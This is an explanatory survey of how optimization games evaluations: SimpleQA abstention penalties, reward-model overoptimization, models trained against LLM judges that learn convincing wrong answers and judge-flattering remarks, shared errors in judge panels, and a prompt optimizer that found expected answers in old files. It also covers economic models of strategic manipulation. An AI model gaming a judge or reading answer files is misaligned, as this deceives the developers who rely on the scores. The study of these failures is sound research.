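The *Nature* article reports results for four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA. It gives each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1, which are enough to calculate how often the model was wrong and how often it declined to answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
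| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and had by far the lowest accuracy, though the answers it gave were slightly more reliable than those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. When it was instructed to always guess, its accuracy rose to 46%.

The researchers then added a check in which each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The check reduced accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. But with a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. It also helped every model when the question stated the penalty.

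The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues found that at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

Such penalties create a different problem when they are used as a training reward. If a model is right on 30% of questions and cannot yet tell which ones, a penalty of 1 gives it an average of −0.4 for answering everything and 0 for answering nothing, so training first teaches it to decline. Once it has stopped answering, it rarely produces a correct answer for training to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error often led models to decline every question. Plain right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" altogether.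 *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may fail to prevent this collapse into declining, and that recovery is possible but extremely slow.

Under these rules, declining to answer itself becomes a quality cue, and a model can overuse it as others overuse length. The size of the reward for declining therefore matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

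## Training against a model judge

Wen and colleagues' models misled human evaluators. When the evaluator is a reward model or a model judge, developers can train against it for as long as they like, so it matters how much they can optimize against its score before the score stops tracking quality.

### How much optimization a reward model can take

The classic study of optimizing against a model judge is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. Then they optimized answers against a small model's score, using both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, while tracking the large model's score.

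They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model (the KL divergence). With the starting model's quality set to zero, true quality closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off, and both depend on the small reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, quality then peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The amount of drift is d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the reward model is picking the best of about 147 answers at the first point and about 24 million at the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

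The small model's score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. Regressional failure explains part of the gap, but it can't explain the fall if the random error is well behaved, because a higher score would then still mean higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mainly due to extremal failure, because optimization produces answers unlike the ones used to fit the small model. The score still rises because the process selects for high scores.

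Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. Penalizing drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the best quality achievable at a given amount of drift. One weakness is that the study measured "true quality" with another reward model, which may share some of the smaller models' mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in these methods and may have made it worse, which could be a case of bias substitution.

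### A model trained on its own verdicts

In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimization helps at first and later hurts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a case in which optimization raised the judge's score but barely affected accuracy. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as both writer and judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then graded them without seeing the correct answers. Training made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked its answers to 1,319 new problems against an answer key that was not used in training.

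The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The model made about as many mistakes as before, but the judge accepted more of them. On a smaller set of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted after training were tidy, with errors in the arithmetic, and were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a correction for length would not have caught them. When Zhou used the same method to reward correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts must have caused the inflation.

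The size of the gap depends on three quantities:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected).

It can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. This limit follows from arithmetic, since no judge can pass more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. It becomes a prediction only if we also assume that training leaves accuracy unchanged. How close training came to the limit is more informative.

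| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The large gaps come from an artificial setting. Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a brief explanation to keep accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the model got most problems right, so there were few errors to disguise. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and current models solve such problems easily.

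But any model is often wrong on problems near the limit of its ability, and Zhou found a similar gap on such problems without suppressing reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the ones it judged best. Compared with taking one program at random, this raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the model's approval and the true pass rate from 20 points to 59.

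The effect does not always appear. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. In the three runs with inflated scores, the answers became longer, so wrong answers that pass a model judge are not always short.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested for the same pattern using a different training method, GRPO, and models that wrote out their working. Wang formed 12 pairings of various judges with two very small writers (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve in any of the 12. In one accepted answer, every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

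The effect of training depended heavily on the judge. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller writer's answers rose from 62% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang also trained both writers on the true answers, which raised the larger writer's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one. The judges therefore cannot fully explain the smaller writer's lack of progress.

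### Why a panel of judges accepted the same errors

One defense is to require several different judges to agree. Zhou had models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) grade the trained model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the lowest figure. In that run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the figure by only two percentage points. The panel also did poorly at recognizing good answers, accepting only about 64% of the correct ones.

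A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, but these judges largely made the same ones. Suppose 20% of wrong answers look polished, and each of three judges accepts 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 27% of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 2% of the time. Because they all respond to polish, they would do so 17% of the time. If training then made every wrong answer look polished, all three judges would accept 86% of them.

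Zhou proves a general version of this, assuming that every judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as some shared signal of plausibility rises. Under that assumption, no voting rule can reliably reject the most plausible wrong answers, as long as an extra vote in favor never counts against an answer. This holds whether the rule requires one vote, a majority or all of them. The assumption about the judges is strong, because real judges also differ in ways unrelated to plausibility. But they do share many cues. For example, four of the five judges in Soumik's formatting test strongly favored Markdown, so a panel of those four would favor it too.

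Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that was not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. The writer had apparently learned something that works on judges in general.

Judges share errors even when nobody has trained a model to fool them. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

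n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, so that ten judges were worth 3.5. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different styles of prompt, did not get rid of the shared errors.

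### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, its false-positive rate was still 71.9%. Zhou had more success requiring the judge to write down its own answer, compare it with the one it was grading, and accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer it was grading while it solved the problem. This test used only 128 problems, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. But on the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that did not see the answer until it had solved the problem also accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of correct ones.

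According to Zhou, seeing an answer draws the judge towards it, and committing to its own answer first prevents this. But the two procedures also differ in other ways. The ordinary judge had to return its score before its explanation, so it probably had no space to work through the calculation it was told to do. The new procedure also replaces the judge's opinion with a check that two answers match, so good presentation can't affect the result.

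The check also limits how often the judge can go wrong. If it works out its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on those problems).

The judge solved about 93% of these problems, so the limit is 7%. When Zhou used this kind of judge as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero on about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy in mathematics did not improve.

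Having the judge answer first worked so well partly because the task was easy for the judge. The model got 20% of problems right with its reasoning suppressed, but as a judge it could solve nearly all of them. On the coding problems, answering first widened the gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For a judge with eight billion, it narrowed the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) also reports that answering first made outcomes worse in both runs on a task the judge could not solve. In one of those runs, the final outputs were exactly as accurate as the judge's own answer. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it does not yet work for essays or advice.

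Debate might help with tasks that the judge cannot solve, though it still relies on the judge to recognize the better argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a second model criticizes an answer before the judge decides. Without this critic, the answering model learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the answering model of misreading the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the answering model reply helped more with the weakened judge than with the standard one.

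### Which weaknesses training finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that training never finds. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the deciding quantity is what they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the model produces a pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of answers with a meaningless pattern, but the model writes only one such answer in a thousand. The pattern earns an average of 0.9 rewards per thousand answers. A second pattern, which the judge accepts 30% of the time and the model writes 20 times in a thousand, earns 6. Training has far more opportunities to reinforce the second pattern, even though the judge rejects a much larger share of the answers that contain it.

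To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught a small model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of empty answer it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. All 12 runs involved hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. A developer can therefore learn more by testing the judge and the model together than by testing the judge alone. The researchers had to teach the model these empty answers because it hardly ever produced them by itself, so the runs do not show how often models learn to exploit judges in ordinary training.

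In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in the judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a certain feature. They therefore knew what the model being trained could exploit. In training on instruction-following, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116, one for a particular format at about step 301, and one for praising itself at about step 478.

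This order matched how strongly each feature correlated with good work early in training. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was clearly less common. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to appear in them, so the model was already using the favored words more. If this holds generally, models will tend to exploit the most reliable quality cues first. The evidence is limited to six runs in which the model exploited the bonus. In two others it never did, possibly because it hardly ever produced the feature.

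### What a model carries over to new questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studies how a judge's verdicts on training questions change what a model does on questions it has not seen. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point.

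Rewarding a particular wrong answer to one question didn't affect answers to new questions. In one test, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it would accept 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would produce. By contrast, when the grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, the models also wrote longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs.

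Yue and Vance put the various grading errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Grading error | Effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
| Rejecting the right answers that one particular judge rejects | 26% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
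| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

The judge's errors carried over to the trained model most when they affected a whole type of question. In one set of runs, the judge was Qwen3.5-9B, with a high threshold for accepting answers so that Llama would learn to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Its estimates were close to right. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was about 98%. After training, Llama still named the capitals of present-day countries, but it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states that it had answered correctly before.

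Yue and Vance then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, by hand. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all the verdicts were favorable and 90% when all were unfavorable. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not lost the answers.

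A developer could easily miss this, because the strict judges changed which known answers the models refused without making them refuse more overall than random rejections did. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, did not help either. Models trained on it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known, because the judges all rejected the same kinds of answers.

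The grader's correct knowledge carried over to new questions no better than its particular mistakes. Even when the grader had the answer key, training against it corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Yue and Vance explain that the grader is absent when the model meets a new question, so the model can use only its own confidence and whatever it can recognize in the question or its own answer. It can detect that an answer is long or that a question is about a former state, but not whether a date it has never learned is correct.

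A cue therefore generalizes if the model can recognize it in new work, whether or not it still correlates with quality there. Length, format and tone all meet that condition. This also fits Zhou's results, in which the model's errors on new problems were more convincing after training. The model must have learned a way of presenting wrong answers, not just particular wrong answers that the judge scored highly.

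These were small models giving answers of a few words, and a penalty kept them close to their starting versions. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in a test of when models refuse requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the question remained open. It is also unknown whether doubts about a topic spread in the same way when models write long answers.

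Training on trivia, at least, did not require a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded "I don't know". On average, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the models refused only about 10% of the questions about former capitals that they had known the answers to. But the rule also rewards errors that a model makes consistently. In one of the six combinations of model and question set, the model was so overconfident that the rule needed a stricter cutoff, and finding the right cutoff requires some questions with known answers.

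### Prompts tuned against a judge

Many companies use software to improve their prompts instead of training models themselves. One language model rewrites the prompt, a judge scores the results, and the program keeps whichever version scores best. This search can exploit the judge even though the model's parameters never change.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In one compliance task, the judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain legal terms heavily. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts. The compliance test sets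 had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are rough, but the rise is too large to come from only one or two cases.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. In an early prototype that tuned the judge's own instructions, the optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then not read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores on average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the prototype selected the broken prompt. In another case, systems that could read files found the expected answers in old results and scored 100%. One of them scored 68.1% without file access.

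That second failure was discovered because one test case was faulty and no system could have passed it without cheating. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Fixed rules also check each proposed change to a prompt, and the judge cannot override them. These rules can catch a missing rubric, but not an explanation stuffed with legal terms, because that is still valid text.

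Wahi also tried to improve the judge. After four rounds of rewriting its rubric for code quality, exact agreement with the reference scores had slipped from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the score, with the same rubric, then raised agreement to 51.9%. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code repositories in the test, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

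The judge's strictness also affects what the optimizer learns. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) compared prompts tuned against strict and lenient judges on legal questions. Tuning against strict judges produced narrow prompts that overfit the training cases. Prompts transferred better from lenient judges to strict ones than from strict to lenient, and those tuned against lenient judges sometimes beat prompts tuned directly against the strict judge that graded them. The study therefore recommends tuning with lenient judges. But high scores from several judges are weak evidence of quality when the judges accept the same wrong answers, as they did in Zhou's experiments.

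## Mathematical models of scoring when producers respond

Paper mills, link farmers and Wahi's prompt optimizer all responded to existing scoring rules. Economists and computer scientists have also studied which weights an evaluator should choose if it knows that producers will respond to them. Their models simplify heavily, but they give exact conditions under which a cue keeps its value and quantify how much to discount a cue that producers can game.

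### Costs that keep a cue informative

A cue can reveal every producer's quality exactly, even though all producers are trying to look good, if each further increase in the cue takes less money or effort for better producers. The economist Michael Spence gave this condition, the best known of its kind, in 1973, in work on education as a signal to employers. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) restates it for scoring rules.

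Suppose the invented question-and-answer site gives its top positions to answers that include a worked example. A good writer needs one hour to write the example and a weak writer needs three. If writers will work up to two hours for a top position, only the good writers will include an example. The cue then separates the two groups perfectly, even if the good writers only want the position and readers learn nothing from the examples.

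Spence's condition therefore concerns how hard a cue is to raise, not producers' motives. It fails when that difficulty depends on something other than quality. If software can produce a worked example in a minute, weak writers will include one too, as happened with tailored cover letters once language models could write them. Links between websites came closer to meeting the condition when a page had to be good to attract them than when a program could generate a link farm.

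### Quality and gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik's model covers the case where the condition fails. Producers differ in their quality, η, and in their gaming ability, γ. The evaluator sees only a cue, x, and gives each producer a score of βx plus a constant, where β is the weight. Without gaming, the cue would equal quality. A producer gains one unit for each point of score, and pays

(x − η)² / (2mγ)

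for moving the cue away from its natural level. The number m measures how easy the cue is to manipulate for everyone, or how much is at stake. Raising the cue by one more unit earns the producer β and costs (x − η)/(mγ). The producer stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = η + mβγ.

If m = 1 and the weight is 1, a producer with quality 2 and no gaming ability has a cue of 2. A producer with quality 0 and gaming ability 2 has the same cue, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. If the weight were 0.5, the second producer's cue would be 1.

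If both producers had the same gaming ability, their cues would rise by the same amount, and the evaluator could subtract that amount. In this model, gaming reduces accuracy only when producers differ in gaming ability, because the evaluator mistakes those differences for differences in quality.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes make a cue more informative about gaming ability and less informative about quality. It also shows that letting more observers see the cue can make it less useful to the people who already relied on it. If citation counts work this way, a university that starts using them for promotions makes them a slightly worse guide for every other university.

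### Why the best weight is below the refitted one

An evaluator who fits the weight to data from before anyone responded will choose β = 1, because the cue then equals quality. This is the naive weight. Once producers have responded, the evaluator can collect new data and fit the weight again. If quality and gaming ability are independent and each has a variance of 1, the regression gives

new weight = 1 / (1 + m²β²),

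where β is the weight that producers were responding to. When the new weight equals the old one, refitting has nothing left to change. This refitted weight makes the best possible use of the data that producers generate in response to it.

Frankel and Kartik prove that an evaluator who can commit to a weight should choose one below the refitted weight. A score can be inaccurate because the cue contains too little information or because the evaluator uses that information poorly. At the refitted weight, the evaluator uses the information perfectly, so a very small cut in the weight does almost no harm to how well it is used. The same cut reduces gaming, which makes the cue more informative. This gain outweighs the harm, so some cut always improves accuracy.

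The sizes are easy to calculate under the same assumptions. If the evaluator chooses the constant so that scores are right on average, the mean squared error is

loss = (1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from gaming. An evaluator who ignores the cue and gives everyone the same score has a loss of 1.

| Choice of weight | Weight, m = 1 | Loss | Weight, m = 3 | Loss |
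|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Refitted | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Best with commitment | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Ignoring the cue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At m = 1 the naive weight is no better than ignoring the cue, and at m = 3 it is nine times worse. Most of the improvement comes from abandoning the naive weight, and going from the refitted weight to the best one helps much less. At m = 1, this last change reduces the loss due to missing information from 0.32 to 0.26 but adds a loss of 0.03 because the evaluator underuses the cue. Frankel and Kartik show that when quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the refitted one, so their advice amounts to a moderate discount.

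The discount is also hard to maintain. An evaluator who commits to a weight of 0.59 and then runs a regression on the resulting data will find that the best-fitting weight is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the loss to 0.26 at first, but the loss would rise to 0.37 once producers responded, which is worse than if the evaluator had used the refitted weight all along.

Competition makes commitment harder still. A single college has little effect on how much students prepare for an admissions test, so a college that gave the test less weight than the data justified would only make its own decisions worse. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing colleges to end up using the refitted weight. A dominant search engine is in a better position to commit because website owners respond to its rules in particular.

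### Refitting that never settles

In this model, an evaluator who doesn't know how producers will respond may never reach the refitted weight by refitting regularly. With m = 3 and the naive weight as the starting point, successive regressions give weights of 1, 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and the weights eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13.

A high weight leads producers to game heavily, so the cue appears nearly worthless in the next regression. The evaluator cuts the weight, producers stop gaming, and the cue looks reliable again. The loss alternates between about 5.2 and 0.76 and averages 3, so the evaluator would do far better by ignoring the cue. Each regression is correct for its data, but those data come from producers who were responding to a different weight.

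The same calculation shows that refitting settles if m is below 2 and cycles if m is above 2. An evaluator can avoid the cycle by moving only part of the way to each new estimate. With m = 3 and moves of half the distance, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, notes that in a related model with several cues, gradual adjustment by both sides leads to the refitted weights. Gradual adjustment does not lead to the best weights, because an evaluator who only reacts to past data ignores how its own weighting affects gaming.

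Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. The review *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes work by Juan Perdomo and others that established when repeated retraining converges. Their approach assumes that the data change smoothly as the rule changes, and it does not model why producers respond.

### Adding a cue that nobody can game

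Most evaluators have more than one cue. Suppose that m is 3 and that a second cue, which nobody can game, equals quality plus random noise with a variance of 1. In data from before producers responded, the gameable cue matched quality exactly, so a regression on those data would give it a weight of 1 and the noisy cue a weight of 0. Once producers respond, those weights would produce a loss of 9.

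The best weights are about 0.36 on the noisy cue and 0.27 on the gameable one, with a loss of 0.31. Using only the noisy cue gives a loss of 0.50, and using only the gameable cue gives 0.56. So even a cue that producers can easily manipulate deserves some weight, because it still carries useful information. An evaluator who ranks cues by how well they predicted quality in the past may rank them in the wrong order.

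Frankel and Kartik apply this to credit scores. A borrower can quickly reduce the share of their credit limit they use, for example by opening another account, but cannot quickly acquire a long credit history. If so, the score should give more weight to the length of the history than a regression on current data would.

### Hiding the cues from the person who decides

Ball's model separates the company that computes a score from the person who uses it, such as a lender predicting a borrower's creditworthiness. If the lender sees all the cues, it will weight them to fit the current data. Borrowers will anticipate this, so they would not believe a promise to give less weight to an easily gamed cue.

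A scoring company can solve part of this problem by publishing its formula and showing the lender only the total. The lender may know that the formula gives some cue too little weight, but cannot correct this without seeing the cue. The lender can still scale the total up or down, so the score has to be right on average. The best formula therefore gives some cues less weight than the data justify and others more.

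In Ball's model, where each cue equals quality plus independent errors, an evaluator should discount a cue more if producers differ more in their ability to game it. The evaluator should also discount a cue more if it would be very precise without gaming, because precise cues get large weights, which encourage producers to game them. A precise cue still gets more weight than an imprecise one that is equally easy to game, but the difference is smaller than it would be in a regression.

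In one of Ball's examples, two cues are equally precise, but gaming ability varies twice as much on the second. The following figures are calculated from the model, in which ignoring both cues gives a loss of 1.

| How the weights are set | Weight on first cue | Weight on second cue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before gaming | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees both cues and refits | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
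| Lender sees only the best score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Lender can commit to any weights | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Each change is in the direction Ball predicts, but hiding the cues gains almost nothing here. An evaluator who faces little gaming could reasonably skip it. The case for hiding them is stronger when the stakes are high or when producers differ greatly in gaming ability.

### Penalized regression

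Nearly fifty years after stating his law, Charles Goodhart returned to it with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They study penalized regression, a family of standard methods that keep a formula's weights small, normally to stop it from fitting random patterns in a small data set. One of these methods, ridge regression, limits the sum of the squared weights.

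The same sum determines how much gaming inflates scores if the cost of gaming is quadratic. Suppose that raising any cue by a units costs a writer a²/2. On the question-and-answer site, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each writer will raise length by 0.5, citations by 0.3 and confident tone by 0.2. This adds

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

to every score. A tighter limit on the squared weights would reduce the inflation. Lasso, another common method, limits the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. That sum gives the inflation when gaming is almost free up to a fixed amount and prohibitively expensive beyond it.

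Hennessy and Goodhart regard smaller weights as only a rough remedy, because the evaluator can correct the inflation directly. In this example, everyone's score rises by 0.38, so the site can subtract 0.38 from every score and keep the weights unchanged. The correction is exact because all writers find it equally hard to inflate their scores. Frankel and Kartik's lower weights apply when that difficulty varies among writers.

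If the cost depends on the percentage change in a cue, the weight itself has to fall, because writers with long answers will add more words than writers with short ones, and subtracting a constant can't correct for that. With a cost quadratic in that percentage change, a weight of 0.5 in clean data would become 0.37. Each writer would raise the cue by about 37%, and 0.37 times the inflated cue gives the same result as 0.5 times the original.

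For other kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general procedure. The evaluator takes a candidate set of weights, changes the old data as producers would have changed their work in response, and measures how well the formula predicts quality on the altered data. The evaluator repeats this for other candidates and keeps the best. This requires knowing what gaming costs producers. In Frankel and Kartik's model with m = 1, the procedure would find the weight of 0.59 without repeated refitting.

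An accurate score can still waste effort. After the site's correction, no writer gains anything from gaming, but each still puts 0.19 units of effort into it, because a writer who stopped would fall behind by 0.38. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prevent this, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that an evaluator who also counted the producers' effort would choose smaller weights.

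Averaging several formulas also reduces wasted effort. If one formula puts a weight of 0.6 on length and another puts 0.6 on citations, each writer exerts 0.18 units of effort under either formula alone. Their average puts a weight of 0.3 on each cue, and total effort falls to 0.09. The reduction is largest when the formulas use different cues, and averaging formulas that all reward length would not reduce effort at all.

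### Accepting and rejecting

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models yes-or-no decisions as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can then pay to change their features. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. In the paper's best-known example, a school notices that students from homes with many books do well. If the school used the number of books to choose students, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

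Suppose the school wants students whose homes originally had more than 200 books. A book costs $10 and admission is worth $1,000 to a family, so a family will buy up to 100 books to get in. If the school sets the cutoff at 300, families that started with more than 200 books will buy any they need to reach it, and the others will find it too expensive. The school then admits exactly the students it wants, even though books have no effect on how well a student does.

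Hardt and colleagues prove that an evaluator can learn rules of this kind efficiently from examples if the cost of a change is just the difference in price between the new features and the old ones, as it is with books. For arbitrary costs, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what it costs spammers to change the reviews. It beat a standard classifier even when gaming was slight and the estimated costs were wrong. But the gaming was simulated, and real spammers might have found changes the researchers had not considered.

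The higher cutoff makes good applicants pay for books they don't need. It also works only if everyone faces the same costs. If some families can get books for $5, they will buy up to 200, and those with more than 100 books can reach the cutoff. Podimata describes work by Lily Hu and others in which the best rule for two groups with different costs wrongly rejected some people in the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepted some in the advantaged group.

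### Should the weights be secret?

The obvious argument for secrecy is that producers cannot respond precisely to weights they don't know. In Frankel and Kartik's model, secrecy might work like a reduction in m. If it lowered m from 3 to 1, the loss at the refitted weight would be 0.32, compared with 0.56 if the evaluator published the best weight when m is 3.

Secrecy may not last, though, because producers can learn hidden weights from leaks and past decisions. Hardt and colleagues add that regulations sometimes require disclosure.

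Secrecy also removes the benefit of commitment. Suppose m stays at 1 whatever the evaluator does. If producers expected a secret weight of 0.59, the evaluator could predict better by using 0.74, and producers would realize this. The only weight that both sides can correctly expect is the refitted one, 0.68. Publishing 0.59 reduces the loss from 0.32 to 0.29 because it convinces producers that they will gain less by gaming.

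Secrecy also makes producers' behavior harder to predict. If the school hides its cutoff, it no longer knows how many books families will buy. A cutoff of 300 would reject a child from a home with 250 books whose parents had bought no extra books, while a cutoff of 200 would admit children whose parents had guessed the rule. Podimata reports that Ganesh Ghalme and others compared published and hidden rules and found that either can be more accurate, depending on the case.

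An evaluator can also release only part of its scoring rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead to more accurate decisions than publishing the whole rule, because it can help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough for them to pass too. One of the paper's examples is a technology company that tells job candidates which topics the interview will cover.

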